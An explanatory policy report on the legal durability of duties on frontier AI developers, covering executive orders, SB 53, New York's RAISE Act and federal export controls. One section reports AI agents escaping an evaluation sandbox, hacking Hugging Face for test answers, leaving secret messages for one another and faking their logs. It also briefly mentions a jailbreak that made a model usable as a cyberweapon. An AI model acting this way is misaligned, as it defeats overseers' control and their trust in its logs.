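# How durable are legal obligations on frontier AI developers when governments and company policies change?

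## What rules can bind an AI developer, and who can change them?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Several US laws and bills identify them by the computing power they use to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Since 2023, lawmakers, presidents and the companies themselves have written more and more rules for this small group, and some of those rules no longer apply. A duty's legal durability is how likely it is to stay in force, keep its scope and be enforced after a government or company changes its position. Durability depends largely on the kind of document that contains the duty.

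A reporting duty requires a developer to tell an authority when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create such a duty, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it to expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An evaluation duty requires a developer to test its models and safeguards, or to let outsiders test them. Six companies made a similar commitment in September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and promised that an independent auditor or evaluator would check their controls. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish information. California's SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks. *Legal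 Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) described the law as light-touch because every frontier developer already wrote and published such protocols.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, the accord is a promise, and SB 53 is a state statute. This difference determines who can remove the duty, though someone comparing only the wording could easily miss it.

### How the instruments rank

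In American law, a higher-ranking rule overrides a lower-ranking one when they conflict. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by federal statutes, which Congress passes, and then regulations, which are binding rules that agencies make under powers granted by statute. State statutes rank below valid federal law. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Agencies also publish policy statements, which explain their view of the law but do not bind the public. Voluntary commitments, which are promises that no law requires a company to make, and internal company policies have no legal rank.

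| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Usual speed of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | Congress normally proposes amendments, by two-thirds of both chambers; three-quarters of the states ratify | Every level of government | The same bodies, by a further amendment | Years, if ever |
| Federal statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its terms, the president included | Congress, by a later statute; a court that finds it unconstitutional | Months to years |
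| Federal regulation | An agency with power from a statute | Companies and people within that power | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; a court | Often a year or more |
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies and officials | The same or a later president; a court; Congress, within its powers | A day |
| Policy statement | An agency | No one outside the government | The agency | Days to weeks |
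| Voluntary commitment | A company, often alongside a government or its rivals | No one, by itself | The company | A day |
| Company policy | Management or the board | The company's own staff | Management or the board | A day |
| State statute | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | Companies within the state's reach | The legislature; a court; Congress, by overriding it | Months to years |

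The speeds are rough, and they make the process look faster than it is for statutes. Both chambers must pass the same text, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and a president's veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The new majority therefore cannot put a duty on developers against President Trump's wishes without a good number of Republican votes, and he cannot get an existing statute repealed without a good number of Democratic ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of the pending proposals, similarly cautions that divided government leaves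 the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

Executive orders have no such protection. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Biden signed another order, on AI infrastructure, on 14 January 2025, and Trump revoked it on 23 July that year. Neither revocation needed a vote or a notice period. The notes to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an annotated copy of a chapter of federal law, give the dates for both orders.

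Actions that agencies had taken under the first order were slower to undo. Three days after revoking that order, Trump signed another requiring officials to review all of these actions. Agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind the unwanted ones "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and to grant whatever exemptions the rules allowed until they had finished. Applicable law usually requires an agency withdrawing a regulation to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will survive in court, just as it did when it made the regulation. By contrast, the new order simply gave the director of the White House budget office 60 days to revise two of the office's policy memoranda.

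An executive order also has limited reach. As Bullock explained, it can announce the policy of the executive branch and direct officials, but it is not a law. For example, Trump used Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 to direct agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To command a company, a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, a limit the Supreme Court enforced against President Truman in the Youngstown case of 1952.

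Promises rank lowest among these rules, though they can gain legal force from other sources. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes several ways the September accord could become binding. A regulator or private party could bring a claim for unfair or deceptive practices against a signatory that fails to do what it promised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, could act if the gap between promise and conduct amounted to a material misrepresentation. Customers could write the accord's terms into contracts, and courts or insurers could come to treat them as the standard of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. These routes are possible but not established. Deception claims would also be much weaker against a company that openly withdraws its promise first than against one that breaks it while still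 claiming to keep it.

### State law and the Supremacy Clause

A state statute ranks below a federal regulation but can be more durable, because the federal government cannot revoke it. Congress can override it, since the Supremacy Clause in Article VI gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over conflicting state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) pointed out that state laws must comply with those higher laws, not with instructions from the White House. An executive order also does not give the Justice Department grounds to sue a state, because government lawyers must base the case on a statute or a constitutional provision. Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which targeted state AI laws, therefore did not itself preempt any of them.

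Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law, and it takes three forms. Express preemption applies when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject or limits how they may do so. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated an area so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for state regulation. Federal regulations can also preempt state law if the agency acts within the power Congress gave it.

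A federal law that sets a floor leaves stricter state laws in force, whereas one that sets a ceiling preempts them. Trahan's redraft of the FRONTIER Act would reportedly preempt only less stringent state AI laws, which would make it a floor.

### Four ways to weaken a duty

Repeal removes the duty. Whoever made the rule can normally do this, and everyone can see it happen, as with Biden's order.

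A legislature can narrow a duty without repealing it by raising a size threshold, adding an exemption or redefining a word. Companies outside the new scope then no longer have the duty. Agencies can try to do the same through regulations, where the statute allows it. Narrowing attracts less attention than repeal because the duty still appears in the law.

Officials can weaken a legal duty without changing its text by not enforcing it. They have enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which breaches of the law to pursue, so a regulator that opens no cases can make a duty nearly worthless without a vote or an announcement. This is also the easiest kind of weakening to reverse, because the duty remains law and a later administration can resume enforcement. That administration may also be able to pursue old breaches if the time limit for bringing a case has not run out.

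Displacement occurs when a higher-ranking rule overrides a duty. A state statute preempted by federal law, for example, remains enacted, but courts will not apply it while the federal rule is in force.

Which of these routes are available depends on the actor. A president acting alone can repeal an executive order and influence how hard federal agencies enforce a federal statute, but cannot repeal or narrow that statute. He also has no say in how hard a state attorney general enforces state law. A company can repeal or narrow its own policy at any time. Only Congress can, in principle, repeal, narrow and displace duties across the whole country, and it is the slowest of these actors.

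### A worked example: the order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), to stop the executive branch from using the term "artificial intelligence". The order's full text, printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other "non-statutory documents". Agencies need not rewrite regulations, contracts or grants they have already issued.

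Congress had defined the older term years before, in title 15, section 9401(3) of the U.S. Code (*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2022). The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto for reasons unrelated to AI. By itself, the definition applies to only one chapter of the Code, but other laws and orders adopt it by reference.

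Trump could not change the statute's wording by order, and he did not try to. Section 3 of his order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the statute, until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress provides otherwise. A later president could therefore change what the new term means for the purposes of the order, but could not change the statute that way.

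The order took effect quickly within the executive branch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was changing its language, and the Food and Drug Administration followed on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* also reported the agency's statement that people submitting information to it had no new obligations. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter likewise found that the order changed no statute, placed no duty on private parties and set no penalty. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House regarded anyone still using the old term as "THE ENEMY", but he named no punishment. Companies may still feel some pressure. Because the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term, Arnold & Porter advised clients to take care over the wording of proposals and filings, but suggested they might keep the statutory term when citing existing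 law.

In the part of the order that bears most on legal duties, Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence", along with any matching amendments to existing statutes. Bullock had observed of a similar clause in the December 2025 order that such a proposal has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it, and that Congress most probably will not. If Congress did replace the present wording with a definition that covered only systems more capable than human experts, any federal duty that borrows the definition would stop applying to systems below that level, even though no one had voted to repeal the duty. A state statute with its own definition would be unaffected unless Congress preempted it as well.

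In late November Trump wrote on social media that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, would soon make the new term, "super intelligence", mandatory. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the commission's staff could issue guidance or question companies whose filings used the old wording. To bind companies, the commission would probably have to go through a formal rulemaking and weigh the costs of the switch against its benefits. Companies could then challenge the rule under the First Amendment as compelled speech. As of 29 November the commission had announced no formal change.

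## Which duties bind frontier developers in the United States now?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. General federal laws apply to AI companies, but the duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo audits come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

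### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sorts companies by computing power and revenue. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and the bill covers a company as soon as training begins. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

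Their main duty, under SB 53, is to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. The company chooses the content, because SB 53 sets no limit on what a model may be able to do and prescribes no particular safeguard. A company with a vague framework therefore has less to breach. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

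A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

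When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. In addition, they must regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are the only regular information the state receives under SB 53 about models that a company uses but has not released.

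Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

A large developer that breaks these rules, fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. For the smallest company in this class, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no penalty under SB 53 if they fail to do so.

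The whistleblower rules are stronger, because employees can enforce them in court. A frontier developer's covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The company may not silence or punish them for doing so. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts may award attorney's fees to employees who win. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

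These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### How New York's law compares

The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's SB 53 word for word. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, their penalties and the agency in charge.

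| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 training operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, comply with it and review it yearly | Same |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Same |
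| Risk from internal use | Large developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set | Large developers send summaries to an office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Critical safety incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | Report to the Financial Services office within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
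| Imminent danger to life | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the office's costs |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections and an anonymous internal channel | No specific section |

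Under New York's registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists its main owners and contacts for official inquiries. It must also pay a share of the office's running costs. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size. The cost-sharing rule may matter more, because it makes the office less dependent on annual funding from the legislature.

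### How New York rewrote its law after passing it

The table shows the second version of the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed it anyway because legislators had agreed to change it.

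New Yorkers call this kind of bargain a chapter amendment. A governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it, so she uses the threat of a veto to get a second bill that changes the first. Here the second bill, S. 8828, repealed and replaced the entire article that the original act had added to state law. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, fourteen weeks after signing the original.

The new version cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also replaced a test based on training cost with California's thresholds, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explained. Developers now report to the new Financial Services office, whereas the original act would have sent their reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

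The amendment also narrowed the range of incidents that developers must report. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a guide to the original text, lists a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" among the reportable events. Such an incident was reportable if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. The amended version uses California's definition, which requires actual harm for most categories of incident.

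Developers did not gain on every point, since the final law kept the 72-hour deadline and gave the new office power to make regulations (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A specialised regulator with its own income and rulemaking power could make the remaining duties easier to enforce than the broader ones in the first version would have been.

Both chambers had to pass the new text, but the episode shows that the ordinary legislative process gives a new duty little protection when the governor and legislative leaders agree to weaken it. They replaced the whole act before its final version takes effect, and no court or federal official was involved.

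### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. California and New York require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess its models, and to disclose how much they were involved in each assessment. Read literally, those rules would allow a company to report that third parties were not involved at all.

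California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. That draft would also have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

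California returned to outside checks on AI in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 provided for the state to approve private organisations to verify the safety of AI systems. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Those drafts regulated the verifiers and auditors but did not require developers to hire them.

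### Why the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a legal analysis from that month, describes what was known at the time. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

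Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported his testimony in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

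SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

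The break-in injured no one and caused limited financial damage, so only the last category could apply. That category requires all its conditions to be met, and Arnold and Llerena found each one open to dispute.

The first condition is deception. In July, no one outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to solve the task. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local's summary, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. These findings, which came out after Snow testified, make deception much easier to argue.

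The evaluation exception in SB 53 is probably no obstacle either. It applies only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. Mission Local described the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which suggests a broader exception than the statute contains.

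The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The break-in resembles two of the listed kinds of conduct, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and escaped their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk also involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered the incident far from harm on that scale. One could argue that agents able to break out of one company and into another have demonstrated the abilities a much worse attack would need. The text does not specify how direct the link must be, and no court has interpreted it in this case.

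Under this design, a developer must decide whether an incident involved deception and increased catastrophic risk before it knows whether it has to report, yet officials often cannot judge those questions without the information a report would contain. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control and deception, and also of other unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. The case for a narrow definition is that it spares companies and officials from handling large numbers of minor reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The burden of handling reports is a fair objection to a very broad duty, but a weaker one when the reports are as short as those SB 53 requires. They need only the date, the reasons the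 incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident was associated with internal use.

California's legislature narrowed the definition before passing the bill. A State Assembly committee analysis records amendments that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". An earlier press release on the State Senate website had described the bill as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". New York's original wording on autonomous behaviour would also have fitted the break-in far better than the version due to take effect. Illinois uses the same definition, so the gap exists in all three states.

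Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that his vetoed bill was right. Newsom's spokeswoman answered criticism of the veto by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's built-in review is limited. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The department's instructions do not mention the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the legislature can amend.

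On 22 August 2026, OpenAI itself proposed an amendment that would require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but its earlier position on SB 53 is less clear. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom asked him to harmonise state rules with federal and international ones but did not name the bill, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The proposed monitoring would help a company notice such an attack, but the company still might not have to report it unless legislators also widened the definition of an incident.

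The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to release them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission and on its terms, and the company can refuse the next such investigation. The two groups could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour as early as May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked.

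### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of these laws has barely begun. New York's duties do not apply until January 2027 and Illinois's audits start a year later, so California is the only one of the three states where officials could have acted on a breach during 2026. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack, but Mission Local's September account mentioned no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53.

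Bonta might not need a reportable incident to bring a case, because SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. That framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. OpenAI could have violated the law if it promised controls that it did not apply during the evaluation, but it is not publicly known whether it did so.

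Even lawmakers have little evidence about compliance. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but incident reports and assessments of internal use go to the state in confidence. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually, in anonymised form, on the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's office starts a year later.

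Before SB 53 took effect, a specialist told CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news outlet, that the law's practical impact would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they received. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reached a similar view a year after the law passed. It describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify the results. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the policy should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in those decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

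## What became of duties created by executive action?

Federal officials began collecting safety information from frontier developers under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, about two years before California's SB 53 took effect. The duty to report ended when the presidency changed hands. The Trump administration has since dealt with the same companies through a voluntary testing framework, an export-control letter and a signed accord. Only the letter legally bound a developer, and it lasted 18 days.

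### The reporting duty of 2023

Section 4.2 of Biden's order drew its authority over companies from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute for steering private industry towards the needs of national defence. Section 705 of the act allows the president to demand reports and inspect records. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start using this power on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies had to report:

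- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against theft and sabotage;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power.

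Until Commerce wrote a more technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the main threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had passed that figure when Biden signed the order, but the duty also covered planned training. Section 4.2 did not set a minimum result for the tests or give Commerce the power to block a release.

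The Commerce Department began with surveys, and in January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the act to compel reports. In September the department proposed a regulation to make the surveys routine. Each quarter, a company would tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about any covered training run or cluster it had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions on the topics listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

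The comment period on Commerce's proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce did not issue a final rule before Biden left office, and it did not advance the proposal under Trump. Some critics had argued that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise a commercial technology. The duty ended before any court had to rule on that argument.

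### What the revocation removed and what it left

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after its signing, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, did not replace the duty that developers had lost. Besides the review of earlier agency actions, it declared a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI and called for an action plan within 180 days.

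A final reporting rule would have survived the revocation, because an agency has to repeal a regulation separately. This protection might not have helped much in practice, judging by what happened to another Biden regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department issued that rule in January 2025 under export-control law, extending export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

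Lawyers still describe the rule's status differently. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, treats the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The difference had little practical effect on companies in 2025, but a later administration could resume enforcement only if the rule still exists.

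Trump's revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act. A 2012 order had already delegated section 705 powers to Commerce, so the department still had the legal power to survey developers but was no longer instructed to. However, most of the act's powers, including section 705, expire unless Congress renews them, as it has done many times. The extension in force at the time of the revocation ran until 30 September 2025, so a president who wanted to revive the reporting duty would have to rely on a later renewal.

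Some voluntary arrangements also outlasted Biden's order. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which ran the testing, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

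The threshold of 10^26 operations may be the most durable part of section 4.2. California and New York put the same number into their statutes, which a president cannot revoke.

### The voluntary framework of 2026

By mid-2026 the Trump administration also wanted to examine new models before their release, mainly because of their potential use in cyberattacks. It postponed a planned executive order in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security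 Agency would use the classified process to decide which models were covered.

Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. This limited release may come well before the public one.

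Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on section 3, but the clause does not stop them from relying on other laws. Section 5(a) expressly preserves any authority an agency already has by law.

Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Most executive orders include this clause. A developer therefore could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days, and a member of the public could not sue to make officials test one. A developer might still have rights under a separate contract, such as a confidentiality agreement.

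Officials finished the framework roughly on time. A White House official confirmed that it was final in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and on 4 August the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration did not publish it, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the contents, based on other reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though one of those people said neither term was clearly defined. Companies submit a version close to the one they plan to launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the company's employees reportedly have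 only limited access to the model.

That last condition could matter because, without it, a company can use an unreleased model internally with no outside check. But the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry officials most.

Nolan also reported criticism from people who disagree about regulation in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming behind closed doors. Both objections bear on durability because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is following an unpublished framework, or whether officials have tightened, relaxed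 or abandoned it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

### The letter that switched off two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Both products share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group.

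Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated one that could make Fable 5 usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.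 It said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which the Export Administration Regulations allow it to send to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement binds the company as soon as it is informed. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this avoids the public notice and comment period of ordinary rulemaking. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress granted the underlying authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also makes wilful violations punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

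In the letter, Commerce cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using these provisions to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

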